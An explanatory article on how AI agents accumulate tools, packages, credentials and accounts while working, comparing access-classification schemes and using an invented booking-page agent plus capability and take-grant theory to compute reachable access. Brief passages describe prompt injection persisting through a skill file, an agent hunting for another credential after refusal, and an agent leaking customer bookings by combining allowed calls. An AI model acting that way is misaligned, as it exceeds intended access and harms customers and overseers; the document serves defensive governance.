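# AI agents that gain tools, packages and accounts while they work, and how to keep their access classification true

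## What an access classification records and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and calls another, until it judges the task done. Tools can change files, query databases and spend money, so someone has to decide what the agent may access. An access classification records that decision as a label or risk tier that reflects what the agent can read, change or use, ideally with a list of the underlying permissions. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and answers for its access.

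Deployers usually classify an agent's access once, before it starts work. While it works, the agent can install software, connect tools, open accounts and obtain new passwords, and people can widen its permissions, but the classification stays the same. Whether it is still accurate depends partly on what it was meant to record, and writers on agent security define "access" differently.

### Agents, tools, credentials and skills

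The agents that millions of people use have converged on one design, according to *Pincer* (2026), a proposal for controlling which resources agents can use. A model reads the user's prompt, consults a memory and works through the task with tools, which act on things like files and web pages. It all runs inside a sandbox, which limits what the program can affect, under a policy that the user can edit. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats deployment as the point where a capable model becomes a system with real consequences, because that is when someone connects it to real tools, sessions and permissions. An access classification should therefore cover the model together with its connections, since the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another.

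A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command line. The agent's software shows the model a description of each tool, the model writes a structured request, and the software carries it out and returns the result. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal. Something outside the model still has to decide whether to allow the call.

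Tools often come in bundles from a tool server, a program that offers them to an agent, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the protocol came from the AI company Anthropic in 2024, and its latest version is dated 28 July 2026. A server may run on the same machine as the agent or on somebody else's. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a database server that supplies tools for querying the data and a description of how the database is organised. A server's tools can change after the agent has connected, and the server can send a notice of the change, but only to software that has subscribed to such notices.

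A credential is a secret, such as a password or an API key, that proves a right to use a service. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot tell the intended agent from any other holder. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines an access token as a credential that represents particular attributes of access, such as scope and lifetime. A scope lists the operations and resources for which a credential is valid. Scopes tend to be coarse. For example, a scope named "email.send" permits sending email but cannot specify the recipient or the task that the user had in mind.

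A skill is a file of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. The format has been an open standard since December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, then loads the full instructions when a task needs them. An experimental field lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use. Support for this field varies between agents, but where it is supported, a file that looks like documentation changes what the agent can do without asking for approval.

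### What people use a classification for

The most immediate use of an access classification is to decide whether the agent goes live and on what terms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats defining an agent's limits and permissions as part of assessing and bounding risks upfront. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dates the framework to January 2026 and its update to 20 May.

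Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer a scoring method for much the same decision. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Action authority, for instance, runs from read-only to executing transactions, and system reach runs from a single internal system to third-party systems. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its average. The tier sets the level of oversight, with documentation and audit logs for low-risk agents, a kill switch and closer monitoring for the middle tier, and measures such as third-party validation for high-risk agents. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* presents the finished report as the document to give a regulator, an auditor or a board. The institute developed the method, and all three of its authors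 work there, so this describes the report's intended use rather than providing evidence that regulators rely on it.

An access record can also help investigators after an incident. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a versioned inventory of an agent's tools, credentials, memory and logging. One intended use is as a baseline for checking whether the agent had the authority to take the harmful action and whether there was a trail of evidence. Software could compare two versions of the inventory and flag a new destructive tool or a credential with broader access before the change goes live.

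The analytics firm CyberCube says agents' permissions are one of three areas insurers are watching, according to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to independent audits of agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC expected systems that pass could get better terms, much as cars with airbags do. However, GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced across existing policies.

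An approval board reads an agent's access classification the day it is written, but the auditor and the insurer may read it months later and need it to describe the agent as it is then. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that each assessment of a high-risk deployment name the "approved operating envelope" and the changes that will require a new review.

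### An invented example: the booking page

In this invented example, a company deploys a coding agent with four entries in its access record. One afternoon a developer asks it to build a customer booking page and put it online. By evening the agent has done so, and an accurate record would need five more entries.

| Entry | How the agent came by it |
|---|---|
| Read one repository (a project's store of source code) | The deployer granted it at the start |
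| Write to that repository | The deployer granted it at the start |
| Run commands in a container (an isolated environment on a computer) | The deployer granted it at the start |
| Download from a public package registry (a public library of reusable code) | The deployer granted it at the start |
| Code from 14 packages | The agent chose 3, and those pulled in the other 11 |
| A database tool server with 6 tools | The agent connected it to store the bookings |
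| A hosting account with a deploy token, the credential for publishing a site | The agent opened the account to put the page online |
| Permission to push to the main branch, the version of the code that everyone else builds on | The agent asked and a developer agreed |
| A skill file | The agent wrote it, to remember how to publish the page |

Nobody attacked the company, and the agent did what the developer asked. Counting lines understates the growth, because two of the five new lines cover 14 packages and 6 tools.

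### Granted, reachable and exercised access

Granted access consists of the permissions someone deliberately gave the agent. Reachable access is everything the agent could use now, including through the credentials and systems behind its grants. Exercised access is what it has actually used. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three in *CreepScope* and say that granted and reachable access differ wherever an agent holds credentials or can delegate work. Their simulator has no credential or delegation paths, so the two are identical there, but they say an audit of a real deployment would have to test both.

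In the invented record, whether the 14 packages put the registry entry out of date depends on which kind of access it records. If it records granted access, the entry is a single permission to download, and it is still accurate in the evening because the company allowed downloads. If it records exercised access, the entry is empty in the morning and out of date by evening, when the agent has downloaded the 14 packages. If it records reachable access, the entry covers every package that anyone has published there from the first minute, so it already included the 14, provided the assessor understood what "public registry" includes.

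Granted access is easier to establish than exercised or reachable access because it is recorded in the settings, but the same list of grants can correspond to different access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to create a cloud computer. The same request can produce a machine that reads only the data for its task or one attached to a much broader identity, and the order and the receipt match in both cases. Exercised access is taken from logs, which don't show what the agent could do tomorrow. Reachable access seems the right measure for approval or insurance, where the worst case matters, but it is the hardest to establish because someone has to reconstruct it from active tokens, delegated credentials and open sessions.

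Published schemes do not always separate these kinds of access. *AgentRiskBOM* defines "authority drift" as a change in what an agent is "able or permitted to do", which combines reachable and granted access. Liu and colleagues grade action authority by the actions an agent can perform, which is closer to reachable access. A deployer can choose any of these meanings, but a label cannot be checked unless its meaning is stated, because the same event can make it false under one meaning and leave it true under another.

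A classification might also refer to a fourth thing, the agent's access ceiling, which is the most the agent could reach given the limits that something outside it enforces. In the morning the agent had no hosting account to use, but perhaps nothing stopped it from opening one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user fix such a ceiling when granting access, so that nothing the agent does later can raise it. A classification of the ceiling would stay true as the agent gained access beneath it, though it would tend to show broader access than the deployer had hoped.

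### Three ways a classification becomes false

Some classifications are wrong from the start because the assessor missed something the agent could already reach. Suppose the container in the example had held a developer's key to a cloud service. Every command the agent ran could have used that key, but the record would not have listed it. This kind of permission, which a program has because of where it runs, is called ambient authority. Watching for changes would not reveal the omission, because the key was already there when the access was classified.

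Other classifications start out true but go out of date when the agent or a person adds access. Access expansion is any growth in what an agent can reach after deployment, authorised or not. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gained email, files or payment. They also count a change to the tool server as access expansion. In the booking example, the operator of the database server could add a seventh tool without anyone at the company doing anything.

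An agent's access can expand without changing its risk tier, which makes the expansion easy to overlook. Under the rubric of Liu and colleagues, without their supplement for coding assistants, an assessor who sees only one internal repository would give the invented agent a 1 for system reach and a 2 for action authority, since it can modify content. If no other dimension scores a 3, the agent is medium risk. By evening it also has a hosting account, which is a third-party system, so it becomes high risk. A stricter assessor would count the public registry as a third-party system and rate the agent high risk from the morning, so nothing it acquired later could change its tier. That rating would still be correct at the end of the day, but the list of the agent's access would be missing five entries. Liu and colleagues advise reassessment after any change in capabilities, tooling or deployment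 context, which taken literally would mean several reassessments in a single afternoon.

An agent can also keep access it no longer needs. Once the booking page is online, the agent may have no further use for the push permission or the deploy token, but both still work. Yu and colleagues call this privilege creep, a capability that "stays reachable after its last justified workflow step", and propose ways to measure it. An entry such as "deploy token, for publishing the booking page" then lists a token that still exists, but for a purpose that has ended. Ordinary bookkeeping can hide the problem by making a transaction look closed. Zhu and Wang describe a purchase that the buyer returns for a refund while the credential that came with it remains valid.

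Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent's need for access can change while the agent, its tools and its permissions all stay the same. If the coding agent had held permission to push to the main branch since the morning, no entry would have changed when it went from editing the page to publishing it, yet its next mistake would have reached everyone who builds on that branch. Their argument is formal and they give no measurements, but it rests on little more than the observation that a permission can go unused in one phase of a task and matter in the next. To capture this, a record of access would also have to include the phase of the work for which someone judged the access acceptable.

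A single entry can go wrong in all of these ways. If the deploy token covers every site on the hosting account, the entry "token for the booking page" was too narrow from the start. If the agent later publishes a second site on the same account, the token can change that site too. And if the company drops the booking page but nobody cancels the token, the token still works.

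## Classifying an agent before it is deployed

Four published schemes cover the first assessment, and each gives a different kind of result. Liu and colleagues assign an agent one of three risk tiers. Amazon's cloud business has four scopes, Meta has a rule that an agent either meets or breaks, and IMDA has a list of risk factors that organisations turn into their own tiers. Any of these can describe the coding agent when it starts work, but they differ in how much of the access it gains by evening would show up in the result.

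### What the schemes measure

The scheme of Liu and colleagues is the most mechanical. The assessor records the agent's type, name, ID, industry and main region, then picks one of five autonomy levels. At L1 the user directs every action, at L2 the user and the agent plan together, at L3 the agent leads and consults the user, at L4 the agent stops for approval only in specified risky situations, and at L5 the user can only watch. The assessor then assesses the agent on the twelve dimensions, which include action authority, system reach, how many people a mistake could affect (blast radius), how long the agent's memory lasts, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is, and by what paths data can leave.

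An agent is high risk if its autonomy level is L5 or it scores 3 on any dimension. Liu and colleagues also average the scores and say that the average helps to separate low risk from medium. The average adds little under their own rules, because low risk requires a 1 on every dimension and a single 2 makes the agent medium risk. Their example of a chatbot that answers questions from company documents averages 1.17 and is still medium risk. In practice, the highest score determines the tier, apart from the effect of the autonomy level.

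This rule puts many agents in the top tier from the start. In the worked examples, a typical tool-using agent scores 3 for both system reach and data paths just because it calls outside services. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find this too restrictive, but argue that no number of low scores should offset a high one. The rule is reasonable for deciding how much oversight an agent needs, but less useful for tracking its access.

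IMDA separates impact from likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the use case tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the range of its actions and whether they are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to external systems and whether an outside party provides or operates the agent. External systems affect both because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them. Connecting one outside tool server therefore raises both impact and likelihood. The May update, version 1.5, added system complexity and reliance on third parties as factors.

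There is no formula for combining these factors, but IMDA includes cases of companies that made their own. Dayos, which sells business-automation software, classifies requests instead of agents. It scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and "permission modifications". In principle, this prevents the agent from carrying out the most dangerous kind of access expansion, but the automated tier includes "access requests", and granting access usually means modifying a permission.

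In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes agency, the actions an agent is permitted and able to take, from autonomy, how far it acts without a person. The paper's running example is an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent only looks up free times. In Scope 2, it sends an invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it. In Scope 4, the agent reads a summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot without being asked.

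AWS notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but its four scopes raise both together, from none to limited to high to full. A coding agent that edits one repository without a person approving each edit has low agency and high autonomy, so no scope fits it. Scope 3 is the closest, because Scope 2 requires a person to approve every change.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with one danger, prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it ignore its instructions or carry out somebody else's. The rule lists three properties:

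- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session, meaning a stretch of work with one continuous context window (the text the model has in view). If a task needs all three in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions or the deployer needs another reliable check. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent can follow the rule and still have far more access than it needs.

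### Which inputs can change during a task

Some of what an assessor writes down will still be true in a year, and some may be false by the afternoon.

| Scheme | Usually settled at deployment | Can change while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Agent type, name, ID, industry, region | Action authority, system reach, blast radius, memory, reversibility, data sensitivity, paths for data to leave |
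| IMDA | Domain and use case, who provides the agent | Sensitive data, external systems, range of actions, reversibility, system complexity |
| AWS | Who or what starts the work, whether a person approves changes | Systems the agent can use, operations it can perform, resources it can modify |
| Meta | None of the three properties | All three properties |

Liu and colleagues do not include an owner among the fields they use to identify an agent. IMDA covers ownership separately from its risk factors and recommends linking each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Whether an agent's purpose stays the same as it works depends on how broadly someone states it. By evening, the invented agent still fit the description "writes code" but no longer fit "maintains one repository".

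None of the four schemes uses an agent's credentials to determine its tier or scope. Liu and colleagues list leaked credentials as a risk of coding assistants, but the checklist that includes them replaces one that they exclude from the tier calculation. IMDA and AWS treat credentials as something to control after the assessment. The booking agent's deploy token would therefore affect the agent's classification only through the hosting account it gives access to. An assessor who uses any of these schemes should add a list of the agent's credentials, with the scope and expiry date of each.

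AWS treats some growth in access as part of the design. Its description of Scope 3 includes choosing tools autonomously "within defined boundaries", and its description of Scope 4 includes the agent's ability to expand its capabilities. A Scope 4 label would stay true as the agent acquired tools, but only because the label gives so little information about which tools the agent has.

### Scoring the booking agent

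The table below scores the invented agent on the twelve dimensions of Liu and colleagues, first with its four starting entries and then with all nine. The scores are based on three assumptions: a developer can interrupt the agent, customers have started to book by evening, and the public registry counts as a source of files, not a third-party system.

| Dimension | Four entries | Nine entries | What moved the score |
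|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Temporal coupling (how far actions chain together) | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | Hosting account, database server |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | Public page on the hosting account |
| Persistence (memory) | 2 | 3 | Skill file |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | Changes to customers' bookings |
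| Control authority (over other agents) | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 3 | Customers' details in the database |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 2 | Bookings that pile up over time |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Hosting account, database server |
| **Average** | 1.42 | 2.25 | |
| **Tier** | Medium | High | |

Seven scores rise and five of them reach 3, any one of which would have been enough to change the tier. The tier changes only once, when the first score reaches 3, so it doesn't reflect later additions. The 14 packages are the largest addition by count, but they change no score. Permission to push to the main branch would by itself raise the blast radius to 2, which leaves the agent at medium risk. A deployer who keeps all twelve scores, rather than only the tier, can see most of the growth.

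Meta's rule gives a similar result for different reasons. In the morning the agent reads code and documentation by strangers, which is property A, and changes files, which is property C. It also has property B if the private repository counts as private data. An assessor who thinks the code is not sensitive would find two properties and pass the agent. By evening it can also read customers' details and use a deploy token, so it has all three and breaks the rule. An assessor who counts the repository as private data would find all three from the start, so the classification would not change in the evening.

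The difference is that the company can use Meta's rule to work out what to do next. It could have one session install packages and write the page without access to the token or the database, and another publish the page without reading anything from strangers. Meta also allows an agent to switch during a session, for example by browsing the internet first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The booking agent instead gained sensitive access and kept everything else. Even with separate sessions, instructions planted in a package's documentation could pass from one session to the next through the agent's skill file, which it loads in later sessions.

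The developer's approval of the standing push permission does not meet Meta's requirement for supervision either, because nobody reviews the pushes that the agent then makes with it.

Under AWS's matrix, the agent is in Scope 3 all day because a person starts the task and the agent makes changes without further approval.

### Whether two assessors reach the same tier

Several scores in the table are judgement calls that a second assessor might make differently. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a primary limitation and report no test with independent raters. Their typical transaction agent executes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A score of 3, defined as "full transaction execution authority", would move the agent from medium to high risk.

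The closest tests of agreement between assessors measure something other than access classification. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one step of each other in 96.7%. The paper treats these small differences as reassuring, which is fair when scores feed into a larger calculation, but when the highest score sets the tier, a disagreement between 2 and 3 can change the tier. Most of their disagreements involved controls that were described in writing but had no dedicated file to inspect.

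In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people re-scored 25 threats to a protocol that lets agents make payments. Their agreement was 0.802, where 1 is perfect, but with so few threats the plausible range was 0.520 to 0.978. They rated the severity of threats, so the result doesn't show whether they would agree on an agent's tier. Formulas can also produce different labels. The two scoring methods in *AgentRiskBOM* gave the same label in only 46% of cases.

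*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge the engineering maturity of 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. These numbers don't transfer to risk tiers, because the study rated maturity and the judges were not human, but they suggest that an assessor's evidence can matter more than the wording of the rubric. Two people who classify the same agent should at least work from the same export of its settings, tools and credentials, and should keep that export with the result.

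### Grants, reach or ceiling

Each scheme leaves the assessor to decide which kind of access to score. Classifying granted access should give two assessors the same list to work from, and it suits the question of who is accountable. But an agent can gain a great deal of access without any new grant. The company did not grant the hosting account in the example, so a classification of granted access would have missed the most important change.

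Classifying an agent by its reachable access covers the worst case, but that access can change each time the agent connects a tool or receives a token, so a label assigned in the morning may be out of date by lunchtime. The deployer has to be ready to recalculate the agent's reach throughout the day, probably with software.

A classification based on the access ceiling stays accurate for longer, provided that something outside the agent enforces the limits. AWS recommends fixed controls that manipulating the model cannot bypass, covering the agent's tools, operations and data. MSD, a pharmaceutical company cited in IMDA's framework, does something similar with agents built into software it buys. By default, those agents can work only inside their vendor's system, even if they support outside connections.

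In the example, if the container can connect to the whole internet, the ceiling in the morning includes every service that lets a newcomer sign up, and system reach scores 3 before the agent has done anything. If the company blocks everything except the repository and the registry, the ceiling matches the four starting entries and the agent stays at medium risk. But the agent also can't open a hosting account, so there is no booking page until someone loosens the block. This is inconvenient, but it is also the main argument for a ceiling, because the company finds out about the new access before the agent has it.

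An agent's access ceiling depends on who can raise it. If any developer can let the agent push to the main branch, the ceiling already includes the main branch. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have. That limits what developers can grant, but it doesn't affect accounts the agent opens with outside companies, where the developer's own permissions don't apply. Only a limit on connections or sign-ups covers those accounts.

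Most deployers seem best served by basing the tier on the ceiling and listing the grants beneath it. They can then check reachable access against the ceiling. If the agent can reach anything above it, the limit was not in force. Without outside limits, only the highest tier is safe, however short the list of grants.

### Tools, operations and resources

Whichever kind of access the assessor picks, a common mistake is to list tools by name, which can make the classification unreliable. "Database server, 6 tools" shows that a connection exists, but not whether the agent can delete every booking. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

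AWS's definition of agency is a better format because it covers the systems an agent can interact with, the operations it can perform and the resources it can modify. Suppose the database server has five tools that read, create, change, cancel and count bookings, and a sixth that runs any query the agent writes. The sixth tool's entry would be "any operation, every table that the server's credential can open", which makes the other five entries almost irrelevant. An assessor who saw only the tools' names might well think the sixth was the most ordinary.

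General-purpose tools need the most care because a short entry in the record can cover broad access. IMDA contrasts an agent that chooses among a few predefined tools with one that controls a computer and browser, which can do anything a person could do with them. Both might have a single line in the record. An entry such as "Run commands in a container" is also incomplete, because what it permits depends on the network connections, files and keys inside the container. The assessor has to list those as the entry's resources.

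## Working out what the agent can reach from what it is given

Suppose the booking agent's container does hold a developer's cloud key, left in its environment variables, which are named values that any program running there can read. To classify the agent by its reachable access, the assessor has to find permissions like this one and work out what each leads to.

### Permissions that come with the place

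Programmers met this problem decades before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, wanted the compiler to record statistics about how customers used the programming language, so it let the compiler write files in the compiler's directory. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

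The compiler had authority from two sources. It wrote statistics under its own permission and was supposed to write debugging output under the customer's, but its requests to open a file did not specify which permission it was using. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Noticing this in advance would have required checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file. Anyone who grants a working agent another permission has the same problem.

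Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door that opens by itself for the right person, with no key to choose. Unix file permissions work this way, because a program asks for a file without presenting a credential and the request succeeds or fails. The key in the container works in much the same way if the cloud service's command-line program picks it up automatically. The agent runs an ordinary command and uses the developer's access without selecting it.

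Their remedy is the object capability, a reference that identifies a resource and also carries the right to use it. Tymshare's compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would have no effect. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capability systems are fundamentally different from ordinary permission lists.

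Some agent designs apply the same idea to tool calls. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), a capability specifies one tool, the parameters the agent may pass, the type of operation (read, write or execute) and an expiry time. The issuer signs it, and software checks all of this before each call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related design in which a custodian program holds the credentials, validates the agent's grant and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent's container holds no reusable key.

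Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority makes confused-deputy errors avoidable but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen. A program that holds separate keys can still try each one until one works. An agent does the same when it is refused access and searches its files for another credential.

Until a deployer has such a system, the assessor's list of what the container holds should also include shared folders and any identity the cloud provider assigns to the machine.

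### Following one permission to the next

Transitive access is access that an agent gains by using one permission to obtain or operate another. An assessor can compute it with a graph:

1. Write each entry in the access record as a node, including the ambient ones.
2. For each node, ask what it lets the agent obtain or operate, and draw an edge to that. Some edges need two or more nodes at once.
3. Do the same for the nodes this added, and stop when a full pass adds nothing.

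If R₀ is the set of entries the agent starts with, then Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ plus everything that the entries in Rₖ are enough to obtain. The set never shrinks, so if the list of possible entries is finite, it eventually stops growing. The final set, called a fixed point, is the agent's reachable access.

To work out what the booking agent could reach that morning, the assessor needs more facts about the invented company. Its build server automatically runs whatever code the agent writes to the repository, and it stores a token for publishing the company's releases. With the cloud key, the agent can open the company's storage, which holds backups of customer records, and start new machines. The company has never changed a default setting that gives each new machine an identity with administrator rights over the whole cloud account.

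| Step | Entry | What leads to it | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the repository, write to it, run commands in the container, download from the registry | The deployer's grants | 4 |
| 1 | Cloud key | Running commands | 5 |
| 1 | Run any code in the public registry | Running commands and downloading, together | 6 |
| 1 | Run code on the build server | Writing to the repository | 7 |
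| 2 | Read and change cloud storage, including customer backups | Cloud key | 8 |
| 2 | Start cloud machines | Cloud key | 9 |
| 2 | Publish the company's releases | Build server | 10 |
| 3 | Administer the whole cloud account | Starting cloud machines | 11 |

The list of what the agent can reach has four entries at the start, seven after one step and ten after two. The third step adds only one entry, but it is the most serious, and an assessor who stopped at two steps would miss it. A fourth step adds nothing, provided the cloud account holds no passwords for anything outside it. Under the scoring method of Liu and colleagues, access to customer backups alone would put the agent in the high-risk tier, so the medium rating it received that morning was wrong even before it ran any commands.

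The total leaves out two kinds of access that appeared later in the day. The first is pushing to the main branch, which the agent could do only because a developer agreed, so an assessor might draw that edge in a different colour and count it separately. The second is accounts with outside services, which have no natural limit if the container can connect to the whole internet.

The graph is also useful for testing a fix before anyone applies it. Deleting the key removes four entries and leaves seven. Blocking the container's connection to the cloud provider may remove none, because the agent could still read the key and put it into code that the build server runs. If that server can connect to the provider, the total is still 11.

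The result is only as accurate as the edges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools there. An edge labelled "GitHub token" does not show that difference, so edges need the same detail as entries in the record.

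The graph can also overstate what the agent can reach, because a program between the agent and a resource can refuse requests. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that assume only the arrangement of the access graph controls access. If the database server cancels a booking only when given the customer's reference number, an edge from the agent to "cancel any booking" is too broad. An assessor should leave such an edge out only after checking that the server enforces the condition.

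### What an assessor can and cannot predict

An agent can change the company's systems as it works, but the table treats them as fixed while the assessor follows the edges. Miller and colleagues argue that a description of any security mechanism is incomplete unless it specifies how access relationships may change. Two results from the 1970s showed how much the rules for change matter.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table and a fixed set of commands. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects.

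A command "leaks" a right when it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. A leak isn't necessarily bad, since any useful system lets people share files. To get a meaningful answer, an assessor first removes from the table the subjects who could pass on the right but can be trusted not to.

They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses access rights to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next to keep the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command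 that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, none can decide whether the right will leak.

Harrison and colleagues also show that there is a single protection system for which no algorithm works on every starting table. But they stress that the theorem does not rule out answers for individual cases or restricted classes. An algorithm exists if every command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected a faulty assumption in the 1976 analysis of that class. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but in general it is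 then as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

It isn't obvious in advance which restrictions make the question decidable. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1988), it remains undecidable when all deletion is forbidden, even if each command makes only two tests. Forbidding deletion and limiting each command to one test makes it decidable.

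Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found a much quicker answer for the take-grant model, which allows only four kinds of change. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the rules on a graph whose edges carry rights:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over another node can copy that node's rights for itself.
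- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over another node can give it rights that the subject already has.
- Create: a subject can make a new node and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it has.

If every node is a subject, meaning that it can act, then one subject can obtain a right over a file exactly when another subject has that right and a path of take and grant edges connects the two. If several subjects each have some of the rights it needs, it must have a path to each of them. The edges can point in either direction. For example, suppose A can grant rights to C but cannot take any from C. If C cooperates, A can still obtain C's right over the file. A creates a new node and gives C the right to grant rights to it. C grants its right over the file to the new node, and A takes that right from the node.

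Creating new nodes doesn't make the problem harder, because a new node starts out attached only to its creator, and the other rules add edges only between nodes that some path already connects. Two groups with no path between them at the start will never have one. A program can therefore answer the question by searching the starting graph, in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Snyder reports that a linear-time test also exists for graphs that include passive objects such as files, though the conditions on the paths are more complicated.

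Bishop notes that in the take-grant model, any right held by one member of a connected group of subjects is available to every other member. So if a company has five agents that can pass credentials to one another, it should classify all five by their combined access. This assumes that they all cooperate, which is a reasonable worst case. To judge how likely that case is, the company could use Snyder's method for computing the smallest number of participants who would have to act to transfer a right.

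The 1976 theorem is about all systems at once, so it does not rule out predicting the booking agent's access in the company's one system. But Harrison and colleagues assume a fixed set of commands. An agent that connects a new tool server adds commands, so a calculation that was correct in the morning may not cover what the agent can do by the afternoon. To predict an agent's access, a deployer has to restrict how that access can change.

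One such restriction is that nothing an agent creates may have more access than the agent. Bishop describes a class of systems that follow this rule and also ban circular chains of creation, and for these systems the question is decidable. The invented company breaks the rule because a machine the agent starts has more rights than the key that started it. If new machines had no more access than the key, the last row of the table would disappear. The company would also have to stop agents from connecting tool servers or passing on credentials without approval. The graph would then give an upper limit on the agent's access that stays valid until somebody changes the rules.

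Where a company can't restrict the rules, an assessor can still give a cautious answer by counting everything the agent might reach, because the theorem rules out only a method that is always exact. For an agent that can open accounts anywhere on the internet, though, the cautious answer is the highest tier.

### When each call is allowed and the sequence is not

An agent can also do more than anyone intended without gaining a new entry in its list of permissions. By evening, the booking agent can read bookings from the database and publish pages, and suppose the company has approved both. If the agent copies the bookings onto the public page, it discloses every customer's details, even though each call passes a check against the list. This is called escalation by composition. A check that looks at one call at a time could prevent it only by forbidding the agent to read bookings or to publish,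 and the agent needs to do both.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, treats harm that comes from a combination of authorised actions, rather than from any single one, as one of the properties that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on chatbots. Such harm can also happen without an attacker. An agent might copy the bookings because a developer asked for a page that shows which times are taken. Measuring how often agents overstep in this way takes controlled tests, such as *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026).

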